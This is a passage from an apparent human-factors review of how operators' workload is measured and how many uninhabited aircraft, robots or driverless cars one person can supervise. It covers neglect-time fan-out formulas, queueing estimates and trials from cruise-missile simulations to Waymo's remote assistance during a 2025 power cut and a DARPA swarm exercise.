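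The score is 1,000 ÷ 15, or 66.7. Many researchers skip the comparisons and take the plain average, which for the same ratings is 330 ÷ 6, or 55. Two trials can therefore produce scores more than ten points apart from identical ratings, so a reader needs to know which version each trial used.

The index is cheap and needs no equipment, but it relies on the operator's memory, and a single score for a whole flight does not show when the workload was highest. Operators also use the scale differently, so comparing one operator's scores under two conditions is more reliable than comparing scores between operators. No score marks the point at which an operator becomes overloaded.

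A secondary task measures an operator's spare capacity. The researcher gives the operator an extra task, such as answering messages, and treats slow or missed answers as a sign that the main job is using up their attention. The gauges and hidden bunkers served this purpose in the Dixon experiment. A tester who had measured only whether the aircraft reached their targets would have concluded that the second aircraft added no workload, because pilots maintained their performance on that part of the mission and did worse on the rest.

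This may partly explain why reviewers have found mixed results. Bray-Miners, Ste-Croix and Morton (2012) reviewed 53 works for Canada's defence research agency in *Human – Robot Interaction Literature Review*. They found that giving an operator more vehicles generally raised workload and reduced situation awareness, but had an inconsistent effect on performance.

A secondary task has to draw on the same mental resources as the main task to measure how much capacity the operator has left. A spoken quiz may show plenty of spare capacity in an operator whose eyes are fully occupied. An artificial task can also add to the load it is supposed to measure, so a task that is already part of the job, such as handling radio calls, is better.

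Physiological measurements can track workload continuously without interrupting the operator. The heart tends to beat faster and more evenly during mental effort, but it also responds to fear, caffeine and physical exertion. Pupils widen with mental effort and also when a screen goes dark. An eye tracker can record that the operator looked at the fuel gauge, but not whether they took in the reading. Electrodes on the scalp detect changes in the brain's electrical rhythms within a second or so, but they also pick up interference from blinks and jaw clenching. Sensors that shine near-infrared light through the forehead track changes in blood oxygen, which lag several seconds behind brain activity.

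The share of a mission that an operator spends handling tasks is often called utilisation. An operator who handles tasks for 18 minutes of a one-hour mission has a utilisation of 30 per cent. Software can log utilisation automatically, and researchers also use it to estimate how many vehicles one person can supervise. But the log usually records clicks and open windows, so an operator who is watching a video and thinking hard may count as idle.

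### Too little to do

An operator can also have too little work. Vigilance is the ability to stay alert for rare events over a long watch, and in laboratory tasks it commonly declines within the first half hour. Wohleber et al. (2019) set out two competing views of the cause. The psychologist Peter Hancock blames typical laboratory displays, which bore people and give them no sense of control. Real control stations need not resemble those displays, so on his view a better interface could solve much of the problem. Joel Warm and colleagues held that automation makes the decline more likely however good the display is, because it turns an active controller into a monitor. On their view, the job itself would have to change.

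Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013), in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, studied people supervising multiple unmanned vehicles for four hours at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Christin Hart's thesis, *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (2010), describes the experiment in detail. She tested 39 people but lost the data of nine to software failures. The remaining 19 men and 11 women were aged 19 to 32, and 43 per cent of them had military experience.

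Each participant supervised four simulated vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. The automation, advanced for its time, divided the tasks among the vehicles, steered them and proposed new plans. The participant chose areas to search, identified targets and approved weapon launches. The vehicles took almost an hour to cross the map, and only four targets appeared in four hours. Depending on the group, the software prompted participants to review the plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes.

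Participants worked separately, three at a time, in a mock command centre, with snacks, magazines, their phones and an internet connection. They knew a camera was recording them. From the video, Hart worked out that they spent 34 per cent of the time focused on the task, 22 per cent watching it while doing something else, such as eating, and 44 per cent not attending to it at all. Focused attention declined over the first three hours and then levelled off. Yet participants generally responded faster to the system's prompts as the session went on, according to Cummings and colleagues.

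The best performer, a 19-year-old student with no military experience, paid attention to the task for 75 per cent of the session. The runner-up scored almost as well, although he spent about two hours in a political argument with another participant. He kept turning back to his screen, on average 42 times an hour. The other participant used these pauses in the argument to work on a project on her laptop, and did not finish among the best. Cummings and colleagues reported that four of the top five were distracted for more than a third of the time, and suggested that people can manage distraction by switching their attention efficiently.

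These results don't show that distraction is harmless. Across the whole sample, people who focused more tended to perform better, although the link was weak and narrowly missed statistical significance. The evidence that regular switching works comes largely from a few successful people, whom the researchers picked out afterwards. Because the vehicles were slow and targets were rare, looking away for a minute did little harm, whereas an engine failure or a loss of signal might need a faster response. Missy Cummings, who led the research, told MIT News that what matters is whether people can pay enough attention "at the right time".

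Participants in the experiment also made work for themselves when they had little to do. The system required them to be busy for less than 2 per cent of the session on average, but they were busy for 11.4 per cent. They drew extra search areas and revised plans that needed no revision. The three groups ended up about equally busy, although one had to review the plan three times as often as another. The experiment therefore could not test the popular idea that performance follows an upside-down U, with the best results at moderate workload.

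Participants who did more extra work found and destroyed targets faster, but the automation tracked targets slightly less well when these participants interfered with it. An employer who wants to keep operators alert would therefore do better to give them useful work than to let them invent their own.

The experiment also shows that measures of workload can differ widely. The winner was busy for 15 per cent of the time and needed to be busy for less than 2 per cent, yet she rated how busy she was at the midpoint of a five-point scale. Nearly everyone else reported being "not busy" or "idle". She may have had a different idea of busy, or she may have found it hard work to concentrate for four hours, an effort that the log of clicks could not record.

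### How automation changes workload

HFM-078 concluded in 2006 that automation does not in itself reduce workload. Draper and colleagues explained that it may change the kind of work or add to it, since the operator must watch both the vehicle and the automation controlling it. They thought the mental load could exceed that of flying by hand. Hooey and colleagues similarly concluded in 2017, after three decades of research, that automation had replaced physical work with mental work and created new tasks, such as finding out why the software had done something unexpected.

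The autopilot in the Dixon experiment did clearly help, but it was perfect and did only one simple thing, so the pilots had no reason to check it. If it had sometimes flown to the wrong place, they would have had to watch the map again, leaving less time for the camera. How much work automation saves therefore depends on how far the operator can safely ignore it.

Automation also tends to take away the routine work and leave the emergencies. Suppose an operator is busy 20 per cent of the time for 55 minutes, then fully occupied for five when a link fails just as a commander asks for pictures. The hourly average is about 27 per cent, which looks comfortable, but the aircraft may be lost in those five minutes. The abrupt change adds to the difficulty, because an operator who has been half-watching a quiet screen first has to work out what is going on.

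The Predator model by Wickens and colleagues showed where workload might peak in a strike mission. The pilot's load was highest while moving the aircraft into position to fire, when the pilot divided attention almost equally between two displays and was talking or listening about 90 per cent of the time. The modellers suggested reducing conversation once the crew had decided to launch. The sensor operator's load peaked later, while guiding the missile. That task involved no conversation, and the modellers advised against adding any.

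The same researchers distinguished between the load of all the tasks in the mission plan and the load an operator would actually carry. When the plan demands too much, people drop tasks, so their measured workload may look acceptable. A tester who finds a moderate score during a busy part of the mission should check whether the operator has stopped answering the radio.

### Sensing workload as it happens

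If a computer could recognise overload within seconds, it could warn a supervisor, hold back a message or take over a task. The usual method is to record heart, eye or brain signals while people do easy and hard versions of a job, then train software to tell the two apart. During a mission, the software estimates the operator's state from the last few seconds of signals. Detecting overload is easier than predicting it, because a useful forecast has to come before performance suffers.

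In 2007, Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell of the US Air Force Research Laboratory reported an early success in using body signals to time help for operators of simulated uninhabited aircraft. When their software estimated from these signals that workload was high, the simulator made the task easier. Operators did better with this help than with no help or with help at random moments. The improvement was greater when the researchers matched the difficulty level that triggered help to each operator than when they based it on a group average.

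The main obstacle is that people differ, which is why individual settings help. One operator's heart rate at rest may be higher than another's under strain, and the same person's signals change with sleep, caffeine and the position of the sensors. If researchers train and test software on different minutes of the same session, it can score well by learning patterns specific to that person on that day. A stricter test is to train the software without one person's data and then try it on that person. Accuracy has usually been lower in such tests, but a short calibration session for each operator can recover part of the loss.

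Getting a detector to work on a new task is harder still. Hard versions of a task often involve more mouse movements, more talking or a brighter screen, all of which affect the signals. The software may therefore learn to recognise hand movements instead of mental effort, in which case it will fail on a job where the operator sits still and thinks. A developer who wants to sell one detector for both Reaper crews and drivers of ground robots would need to train it on one job and test it on the other, with different people.

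The software also has no agreed boundary to detect. Hooey and colleagues noted that specialists generally accept that overload and underload exist but struggle to define objectively where either begins. Developers therefore tend to train the software on "easy" and "hard" conditions of their own choosing, and a trained operator may be able to handle the hard one comfortably.

A fairly accurate overload detector could still be a nuisance on a long shift, because overload is rare. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of overloaded minutes and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. In an eight-hour shift with ten overloaded minutes, it would catch nine and raise 47 false alarms.

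## Calculating how many vehicles one person can supervise

A military force has to decide how many operators to train and how many control stations to buy long before it can observe when operators become overloaded. Engineers have therefore tried to calculate fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can control, from how long a vehicle can operate without help and how long a person takes to provide that help.

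### Deriving the estimate

Neglect time (NT) is how long an operator can leave a vehicle alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to bring it back to that level. Suppose a small aircraft can search a valley for 120 seconds before it reaches the end of its route, and the operator needs 30 seconds to see where it has got to and mark the next stretch. While that aircraft flies alone, the operator has time to help four others for 30 seconds each. The operator can therefore control five:

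Fan-out = NT ÷ IT + 1 = 120 ÷ 30 + 1 = 5

Olsen and Wood worked out an early version for ground robots in *Fan-out*, a 2004 conference paper. They divided a robot's activity time by its interaction time. Activity time is how long the robot makes useful progress after a command, including any progress while the operator is still attending to it. If a robot works throughout the interaction, its activity time is NT + IT, which gives the formula above. If the aircraft in the example circle without searching while they wait for a new route, their activity time is only 120 seconds and the answer is four. The operator is still in charge of five aircraft, but on average only four are searching. For a car, whose driver can hardly look away, both versions give an answer of about one.

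The calculation depends on generous assumptions. *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme and Cummings, 2007) pointed out that requests for help have to arrive one after another, and that the operator must answer each immediately, always attend to the right vehicle and never be idle while a vehicle needs help. The vehicles also have to be identical and independent of each other, and switching between them must take no time. In the example, the five aircraft would have to request help exactly 30 seconds apart.

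An operator with five such aircraft would also be busy every second of the shift. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite earlier studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Each aircraft in the example takes 30 seconds in every 150, or 20 per cent of the operator's time, so a 70 per cent limit would allow only three.

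### Measuring neglect time

Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time without an operator. They put a simulated robot in a random place, gave it a random goal and timed it until it arrived or got stuck. These times were consistently longer than the times people actually left the robots alone. Videotapes showed that this was because people redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end, and often gave it short, easy goals because they didn't trust it to sort out problems. A manufacturer that measures how long its vehicle can run unattended will therefore tend to overestimate how many vehicles an operator can handle.

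Interaction time is just as hard to measure, because much of it happens in the operator's head. Olsen and Wood divided it into checking all the robots and choosing one, remembering what that robot was doing, solving its problem, and entering the command. Checking takes longer as the number of robots grows, and remembering may too. An interaction that takes 30 seconds with one aircraft might take 40 with several, which would reduce the estimate in the example from five aircraft to four.

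The most direct way to find the limit is to keep adding vehicles until the results stop improving, but this takes many trials because people and tasks vary. Olsen and Wood instead gave each person more robots than they expected anyone to manage and counted how many were active on average. This is quicker, but an active robot may not be useful. If there is only one target to reach, a second robot can move constantly but contribute nothing, which Olsen and Wood called task saturation.

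### Adding the time vehicles spend waiting

Cummings and Mitchell argued that the original formula leaves out a good deal of waiting, which they divided into three kinds:

- Interaction wait time (WTI): the operator is dealing with the vehicle but has not yet worked out what to do and given the command.
- Queuing wait time (WTQ): the operator is busy with another vehicle.
- Wait time from lost situation awareness (WTSA): the operator has not noticed that the vehicle needs help.

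They counted the interaction wait as part of IT and added the other two to it:

Fan-out = NT ÷ (IT + ΣWTQ + ΣWTSA) + 1

The symbol Σ means the sum of all the waits of that kind. If each aircraft in the example waits 15 seconds in a queue and another 15 because the operator is slow to notice, the estimate falls from five to three:

Fan-out = 120 ÷ (30 + 15 + 15) + 1 = 3

Unlike the original formula, the revised one does not follow from the operator's timetable. With the extra waits, each aircraft's cycle lasts 180 seconds, and the operator is busy with that aircraft for only 30 of them. The operator could therefore fit in six aircraft, although each would spend 30 seconds of every cycle waiting for the operator to begin. Cummings and Mitchell counted this waiting as operator time, reasoning that the operator should have been helping the vehicle then. They meant the result as a more cautious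 upper limit and said that it would not predict exactly how many vehicles a person could control.

The formula is also somewhat circular, because the length of the queue depends on the number of vehicles. A researcher has to choose a number of vehicles and run a trial to find out how long they wait.

Cummings and Mitchell ran their experiment with four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. Of the 12 participants, nine were officers or officer cadets and nine had some experience as pilots. None had operated an uninhabited aircraft in service. The automation was advanced for its time, since the aircraft took off with complete plans and flew themselves. Participants changed the plans when something unexpected happened and, in most versions, armed and fired the weapons. Each person did two half-hour sessions, with seven changes of plan in one and 13 in the other.

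The researchers compared four kinds of help with the schedule, with three participants using each: a table of times, a graphical timeline, a timeline with recommendations for avoiding busy periods, and a timeline with automatic arming and firing, which the participant had 30 seconds to veto. In the busier session, including the waits reduced the capacity estimates by 36 per cent for the version with the veto and by up to 67 per cent for the others. Participants using the veto version still had to change routes themselves, so they had more to do than approve or stop the computer's actions.

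Most of the waiting occurred because participants were slow to notice that an aircraft needed attention. This delay averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 for the interaction and 35 for queuing. Participants forgot to fire, left aircraft circling or let them fly into danger. The group with recommendations did especially badly in the busier session, because its members became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the aircraft. The revised formula indicated that they could not effectively control the four aircraft they had.

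These percentages are rough because each group had only three people, and Cummings and Mitchell warned against generalising from them. They also recorded a participant as noticing late whenever an aircraft had a problem and the participant was doing nothing the software could detect, so they could have mistaken silent thinking for unawareness. Everybody supervised four aircraft, so the experiment did not test whether people would have coped with the numbers the formula produced.

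### Random requests and mixed vehicles

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can estimate some of the waiting in advance. Suppose neglect times for the aircraft in the example still average 120 seconds and interaction times still average 30 seconds, but individual times vary randomly.

Such calculations usually assume that times follow an exponential distribution, with many short times and a few very long ones. Under that assumption, an aircraft in a group of five waits an average of 37 seconds for the operator, which is longer than the interaction itself. About 30 per cent of the time, two or more aircraft are waiting while the operator helps another, yet the operator is idle for a fifth of the time. With three aircraft, the average wait is 14 seconds.

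For a mix of vehicle types, the calculation instead adds up the share of the operator's time that each vehicle needs. Nehme and Cummings gave an imaging aircraft a neglect time of 60 seconds, a surface vessel doing the same work 30 seconds, and an aircraft relaying communications 120 seconds. Each interaction took 10 seconds on average. An imaging aircraft therefore needs 10 seconds in every 70, or 14 per cent of the operator's time, while the vessel needs 25 per cent and the relay 8 per cent. Three imaging aircraft take up 43 per cent. Replacing one with the vessel raises this to 54 per cent, and replacing it with the relay lowers it to 36 per cent.

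Nehme and Cummings simulated these vehicles on a computer, with requests queuing for a single operator. They varied how often the operator intervened and whether the operator took requests in order of arrival or importance. Performance fell as the operator became busier, with a correlation of −0.90. A team of different vehicles could do better than a team of identical ones if it made less work for the operator. No people took part, and the correlation partly reflects the researchers' assumption, built into the model, that a very busy operator notices problems later.

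### Modelling what operators choose to do

In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Crandall and Cummings (2008) argued that a useful model needs three classes of measure. Interaction efficiency describes how a vehicle's behaviour changes while the operator attends to it, and neglect efficiency describes how it changes while the operator is not attending to it. Attention allocation efficiency describes how well the operator divides time among the vehicles, which the original fan-out formula treats as perfect. In a first experiment, measures from only two of the classes did not predict results well enough. With all three, Crandall and Cummings could predict reasonably well how results would change with the number of vehicles.

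Crandall, Cummings and Nehme described a fuller model in a paper with the same title, and tested it on 64 people. Each participant directed two, four, six and eight simulated robots in separate eight-minute missions to collect objects from a building. Any robot still inside at the end was lost. To pick up an object, the participant had to find an American city on a map, a task that stood in for interpreting a camera image.

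The researchers built the model from the records of 16 participants who had no extra automation. It repeated the following steps until the eight minutes were up:

1. Draw from the records a time for the operator to choose the next robot.
2. Choose a robot, favouring the situations to which participants had usually given priority.
3. Draw a sequence of events for that robot while the operator helps it.
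4. Draw another sequence for what it does when the operator leaves.

They ran 5,000 simulated missions and averaged the results. Then they altered the records to predict the effects of two kinds of automation they had not included. One suggested cities to the operator and was right 70 to 75 per cent of the time. The other let an idle robot choose its own destination after 15 seconds unless the operator objected.

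| Added automation | Objects collected | Robots lost |
|---|---|---|
| City suggestions | Good match for every team size | Good match for every team size |
| Robots choosing destinations | Good match for every team size | Too few predicted with two robots |
| Both | Too many predicted with four robots | Good match for every team size |

A "good match" means that the prediction fell within the 95 per cent confidence interval around the participants' average, which is not a very demanding test with 16 people in each group. With both kinds of automation, the model predicted more objects and fewer losses than the participants achieved at every team size. Crandall and colleagues suggested that people may have trusted the self-directing robots too much, which the model did not account for, but they had no direct evidence. They had built a separate model for each team size, so the experiment tested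 predictions about new automation, not about additional robots.

Without extra automation, scores were highest with four to six robots and appeared to fall with eight. Participants could have left the spare robots outside, but the records showed that many sent in more than they could handle and then tried to get them all out in the last minute. An operator's capacity therefore depends partly on whether they recognise its limits, and no fan-out formula includes the mistake of exceeding them.

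### Operators who share a fleet

If two operators share their vehicles, whoever is free can take the next request. In the queueing example, an aircraft would wait 14 seconds on average if two operators supervised three aircraft each, but only about six seconds if they shared all six. This assumes that either operator can help any aircraft without first having to find out what it is doing.

Cummings and Mekdeci (2009), in *Modeling multiple human operators in the supervisory control of heterogeneous unmanned vehicles*, simulated teams of three operators who each supervised several vehicles. They tested four combinations of team structure and time between events, and collected data from real teams under the same conditions. The model reproduced all four sets of results within a 95 per cent confidence interval. However, the researchers had used those data to build the model, and said they needed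 more data to establish whether it could predict new results.

In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo questioned whether a force should aim for the highest possible fan-out. In their experiment, 16 people working alone and 32 working in pairs searched for explosives with simulated robots. Half the individuals and half the pairs had six robots that looked for bombs inside buildings. The others also had eight that cleared mines outdoors with less supervision. Each person in a pair used over 35 per cent fewer robots than someone working alone. In the bombs-only task, people working alone used an average of 3.47 robots, while those in pairs used 2.19 each.

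Whetten and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that performance had not declined. In 20 minutes, people working alone found an average of five bombs, while pairs found 3.56 per person. The difference was not statistically significant, but the comparison included only eight individuals and eight pairs. In the mine task, a pair found about 30 mines in total and an individual 28, so the second person added little. The researchers thought there were too few buildings to keep two people usefully occupied, and that the remaining mines became harder to find once the operators had cleared the obvious ones.

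The second person did make the work easier. In the task with mines, members of pairs answered 42 per cent more questions from a simulated commander and reported less mental effort. Pairs found more mines when one member concentrated on them (a correlation of 0.89), but specialising made no difference to the number of bombs found.

The researchers then simulated how operators might use spare time. Two operators with five robots each outperformed one with ten, even after a 20 per cent deduction for the effort of communicating. In the model, operators with spare time could help a robot before its performance fell to the minimum standard, so it spent more time working well. That is plausible for a camera that needs occasional adjustment, but extra attention would do little for an autopilot that is already on course.

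### When many vehicles need help at once

The average request rate is a poor guide to workload in the busiest few minutes. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used queueing theory to estimate how many remote operators the United States would need if all its road vehicles drove themselves. It assumed that each vehicle would make one request every 397 hours, the rate at which Waymo's self-driving system disengaged in California in 2018, and that each request would take five minutes to handle. From those figures, it estimated that 19,072 people working in shifts could support the whole country. The simple fan-out formula would give each person on duty nearly 4,800 vehicles.

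Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, actually has far more staff per vehicle than this. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. They do not watch the vehicles continuously. A vehicle's software requests advice when it cannot resolve a situation with confidence, and it can reject the advice. The two ratios are not strictly comparable, because some of the 70 deal with collisions and emergency services, not all the vehicles are on the road at once, and a disengagement during testing is different from a request for advice.

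Outsiders cannot calculate a better figure, because they do not know how often the vehicles send requests for help. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven American companies, including Waymo and Tesla, how often this happens for its 2026 investigation, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, and all seven refused to answer.

A single event can make many vehicles ask for help at once, creating a backlog, as happened during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Nearly a third of the city lost electricity, and traffic lights went out. Waymo's vehicles can treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a spike in requests delayed answers and left some vehicles waiting in the road. The company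 temporarily suspended service in the area. *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials used Waymo's data to count nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes.

Letting vehicles request help reduces the risk that an operator will overlook one, but it does not shorten a queue. If 300 vehicles request help within a few seconds, 70 assistants are free and each answer takes 30 seconds, the last vehicles wait two minutes before anyone looks at them. Fan-out calculated from a normal day would not predict this delay, because the power cut shortened the neglect time of every vehicle in the area at once.

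The stopped taxis also got in each other's way. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for research on law and technology, staff might have to move particular vehicles first to free the others, which is difficult if the system treats each one separately. When vehicles depend on each other, the order in which an operator helps them can matter as much as the number of requests.

Military vehicles are likely to have similar problems. Jamming could cut the links to every aircraft in a valley, and a snowstorm could blind a whole convoy. If one aircraft has to keep a target in view so that another can attack it, a delay in helping the first holds up both. An enemy who knows that one person supervises ten vehicles also has a reason to cause trouble for all ten at once.

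Waymo responded by sending its vehicles more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions with less hesitation. In the formula, this lengthens neglect time in the conditions that caused the spike. A force could do the same for foreseeable failures, for example by giving each aircraft a safe place to circle if it loses contact, but it would still need spare operators for unforeseen ones.

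### Deciding what counts as acceptable

Neglect time depends on how badly a commander will let a vehicle perform before it needs help. The estimate can therefore change even when the aircraft and operator stay the same. In the valley search, a commander might accept an aircraft that drifts off its route for a while, which could extend neglect time from 120 seconds to 240 and raise the estimate from five aircraft to nine. A commander looking for one wounded soldier might insist on complete coverage. If that cut neglect time to 60 seconds and lengthened each interaction to 40, the estimate would be 2.5 aircraft.

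Nehme and Cummings noted that neither version of the formula measures overall mission success. They described an alternative that adds a penalty for missed targets to the cost of operating the aircraft, then finds the team size with the lowest total. The total rises when the force misses targets because it has too few aircraft, or pays for extra aircraft that add little. Analysts must still judge how much a missed target matters, but this method makes that judgement explicit.

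*Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) tested how people deal with several requests at once. The 23 participants, aged 18 to 28 and with no experience of remote control, guided one to four simulated self-driving cars through motorway roadworks. The requests arrived together, and participants had two minutes to resolve them. They drew a path with the mouse, placed points, or chose from paths the car proposed.

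When more requests came in at once, operators missed more of them, neglected cars for longer and had a higher workload, which rose from 5.5 with one car to 9.5 with four on a 20-point scale. They did best when choosing a proposed path and worst when drawing one, and drawing led to far more missed requests than the other methods when there were four cars. How many cars the same people could supervise therefore depended on how much of the planning the car could do. However, the simulation favoured proposed paths because at least one of them always worked.

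Colley and colleagues suggested that one to three requests at a time might be suitable, but said the limit depended largely on how long a car could wait and how many missed requests were acceptable. Because this limit applies to requests rather than vehicles, one person might supervise dozens of vehicles if they rarely need help and seldom need it at the same time. To set the number of vehicles, a planner has to estimate how many could need help at once on a bad day and how long each could safely wait.

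## Trials of one operator with several vehicles

The only way to check a fan-out calculation is to give people different numbers of vehicles and measure how well they do. Few trials have done this, and far more have put one person in charge of a large fleet and reported that the mission went ahead. Those trials did not measure how much better the same person would have done with fewer vehicles.

### Experiments that varied the number of vehicles

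Writers on uninhabited vehicles often say that one person can supervise about 12. The figure comes from a 2007 study by Missy Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain, in which the vehicles were cruise missiles. The US Navy was introducing the Tactical Tomahawk, which a controller could send to a new target in mid-flight. The missiles flew themselves while the controller monitored their progress and redirected them as the battle changed, so the job was still a form of supervisory control. The simulator, which Cummings had described in 2004, had two screens, one of which showed every missile and target on a map.

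In the 2007 study, 42 Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles. They did significantly worse on three performance measures with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, and had poorer situation awareness. The decline could have begun anywhere from 13 to 16, because the study tested no number between 12 and 16. Performance also fell markedly once people were busy for more than about 70 per cent of the time, so the study is one source of the 70 per cent limit that researchers have since used to estimate operators' capacity.

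Participants did not have to search video or return any missiles to base. The figure of 12 is therefore little guide to how many aircraft one operator could supervise while searching their pictures for camouflaged lorries.

Cummings also used instant messages as a secondary task in the simulator. Some participants became so absorbed in answering them that they neglected the missiles, and mission performance suffered. Answering messages can evidently use up an operator's capacity, just as controlling another vehicle can.

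The US Air Force Research Laboratory tested smaller numbers of aircraft in MUSCIT, a five-year programme that began in 2007. Patzek, Zimmer and colleagues write in *Multi-UAV Supervisory Control Interface Technology* that the aim was to control several uninhabited aircraft from one station, on surveillance missions and in support of troops in contact with the enemy. The programme went through repeated rounds of design, simulation and flight testing, and became one of the demonstrations in HFM-170.

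In a simulation with twelve participants, the MUSCIT team varied the number of aircraft (one, two or four), the number of operators running them (one or two) and the time between target events (30 or 60 seconds). The participants' performance fell as the number of aircraft increased.

Varying the pace of events was a useful precaution, because pace affects an operator's workload even with a single aircraft. If each event takes 20 seconds to deal with, events every 30 seconds take up two-thirds of the operator's time, and events every 60 seconds take up a third. An experiment that varied only the number of aircraft, with events far apart, could have made controlling four aircraft look easy.

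The team then redesigned the station and ran a second round. With four aircraft, operators detected 11 per cent more targets than in the first round and did 40 per cent better on the secondary tasks, which people tend to neglect when they are short of attention. Dixon's student pilots similarly kept reaching their known targets but missed hidden bunkers.

The two rounds were not fully comparable, so the new station may not account for all of the improvement. To isolate its effect, the same people would have to fly equivalent missions with both stations, with half the people starting on the old one and half on the new. Even that comparison would measure the effect of the redesign as a whole and would not show which change helped.

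A flight test with four participants followed. Real flights involve wind, faulty links and poor pictures that a simulation may leave out, so this test was harder on the station. However, it measured the operators' performance less reliably, because with only four participants, one unusually good or bad performer could shift the average considerably.

In *RoboLeader*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2010) described a similar US Army experiment with ground robots. Each participant supervised four simulated robots in one condition and eight in another, looking for targets while keeping the robots' routes clear. RoboLeader was a software agent between the operator and the robots that planned for the operator and proposed new routes when something got in the way. The robots could already steer themselves to a destination and avoid collisions, which was advanced for 2010.

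With eight robots, participants found fewer targets and had worse situation awareness than with four. Those who had an agent to plan the robots' routes finished their missions about 12 per cent faster than those without one, but were no better at finding targets. They still had to search the same pictures. If they found as many targets in 12 per cent less time, they found about 14 per cent more per minute, which could matter to a commander in a hurry but would not help one who needed to find every target.

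Dixon's autopilot had improved the search for bunkers by freeing the pilots from steering. RoboLeader's participants did not have to steer by hand even without the agent, so it could free less of their attention.

### One pilot for four Predators

The US Air Force tried having one pilot fly several aircraft at once, using aircraft already in service. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Strike Predators Now Fly in Fours* describes mid-2000s tests of a system called multi-aircraft control at Edwards Air Force Base in California. One pilot flew two Predators at once, then four. While the pilot attacked a target with one aircraft, the other three could circle.

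Each Predator still had its own sensor operator. Four aircraft normally needed four pilots and four sensor operators, an operator-to-vehicle ratio of 2:1. Using one pilot for all four would have cut the crew from eight people to five, a ratio of 5:4.

The tests established that one pilot could keep four Predators in the air when only one aircraft at a time needed much of the pilot's attention. If each aircraft needs the pilot's full attention at random for 10 per cent of the time, two or more of the four will need it at once for about 5 per cent of the time. If a busier campaign raises each aircraft's share to 30 per cent, that overlap rises to about 35 per cent.

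A squadron can keep spare pilots ready to take over an aircraft when two aircraft need the same pilot's attention at once. That reduces the saving in pilots, and it requires a handover just as the workload rises.

The Air Force did not make it normal practice for one pilot to operate four aircraft, and its 2023 rules still required two people at the controls of each Reaper during the critical phases of flight.

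### A hundred robots in a training town

In the OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme, run by the Pentagon's advanced research agency, DARPA, research teams sent robot swarms through mock towns where the US Army practises street fighting. The sixth and last exercise took place at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied the two people who commanded one team's swarm there. All three researchers worked for organisations that had helped build the swarm.

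The swarm consisted of small wheeled robots and multi-rotor aircraft that cost about $750 to $3,900 each. DARPA had put up printed square codes around the town to stand for enemies, bombs, civilians and pieces of intelligence, so a robot's camera only had to read a code, not recognise real people or weapons. Some codes came with a radio device that could "neutralise" a robot, which then had to stop its task until somebody revived it.

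The commander sat in an upstairs room without a view of the swarm and wore a virtual-reality headset showing a three-dimensional model of the town. A typical mission went as follows:

1. The commander loaded a plan that the team had written beforehand, and started all or part of it.
2. The vehicles assigned to each task worked out their own routes and set off.
3. As they reported codes, the commander ordered further "tactics", such as searching the outside of a building. The commander could name the vehicles or let the software pick suitable ones nearby.
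4. When vehicles blocked each other's way, they first tried to sort it out themselves. If that failed, the commander could tell them to move a short distance and plan a new route, or call them back.
5. Once the swarm had found enough clues, the commander started the next phase, to locate and then secure an important target.

In an article from Oregon State University, Adams compared the commander to an American football quarterback, who selects a play and makes small adjustments to it.

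The often-repeated ratio of one person to 100 robots excludes the other people who kept the swarm going. Team members had to keep changing the aircraft's batteries, which lasted 10 to 20 minutes. Others watched for safety hazards, ran the software that passed on the commander's orders, or walked through the launch area to revive neutralised aircraft.

Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from five parts: mental effort, listening, speaking, looking and physical activity. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone picked up speech, and a meter measured noise. Software converted these signals into a score for each part, then combined the scores with equal weight into a total from 0 to 100. A total of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload.

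Over 12 shifts, the researchers obtained 12,181 usable workload estimates. Of these, 377 (3.1 per cent) were in the overload range, equivalent to about half an hour in 17 hours. No estimate showed underload. The amount of overload varied widely between shifts, and eight of the 12 had at least one overload estimate.

| Start of shift, November 2021 | Conditions | Overload estimates | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
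| 11th, 15:00 | Simulated vehicles only, run from a hotel | 72 of 761 | 9.5% |
| 14th, 08:00 | More than 80 real vehicles | 12 of 2,217 | 0.5% |
| 16th, 10:00 | Official visitors watching | 127 of 1,648 | 7.7% |
| 17th, 12:00 | Strong gusts and network failures | 76 of 1,250 | 6.1% |
| 18th, 13:30 | Two commanders sharing the swarm | 0 of 1,046 | 0% |

On the 16th, the team wanted to impress its visitors by launching everything at once and keeping the swarm busy. The commander normally gave blocked vehicles time to find their own way out, but this time stepped in early. During the about 35 minutes that the visitors watched, 16 per cent of the estimates were in the overload range. After they left, this fell to 5 per cent.

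The longest unbroken overload lasted three minutes and 35 seconds. It came shortly after the visitors had gone, while the commander was trying to work out how many vehicles were still active, how many had been neutralised and which aircraft needed new batteries. The highest single score, 70, came while the commander was trying to find out whether returning vehicles had finished their tasks or been neutralised. The software could choose vehicles and plan routes, but the commander still had to piece together the state of the swarm.

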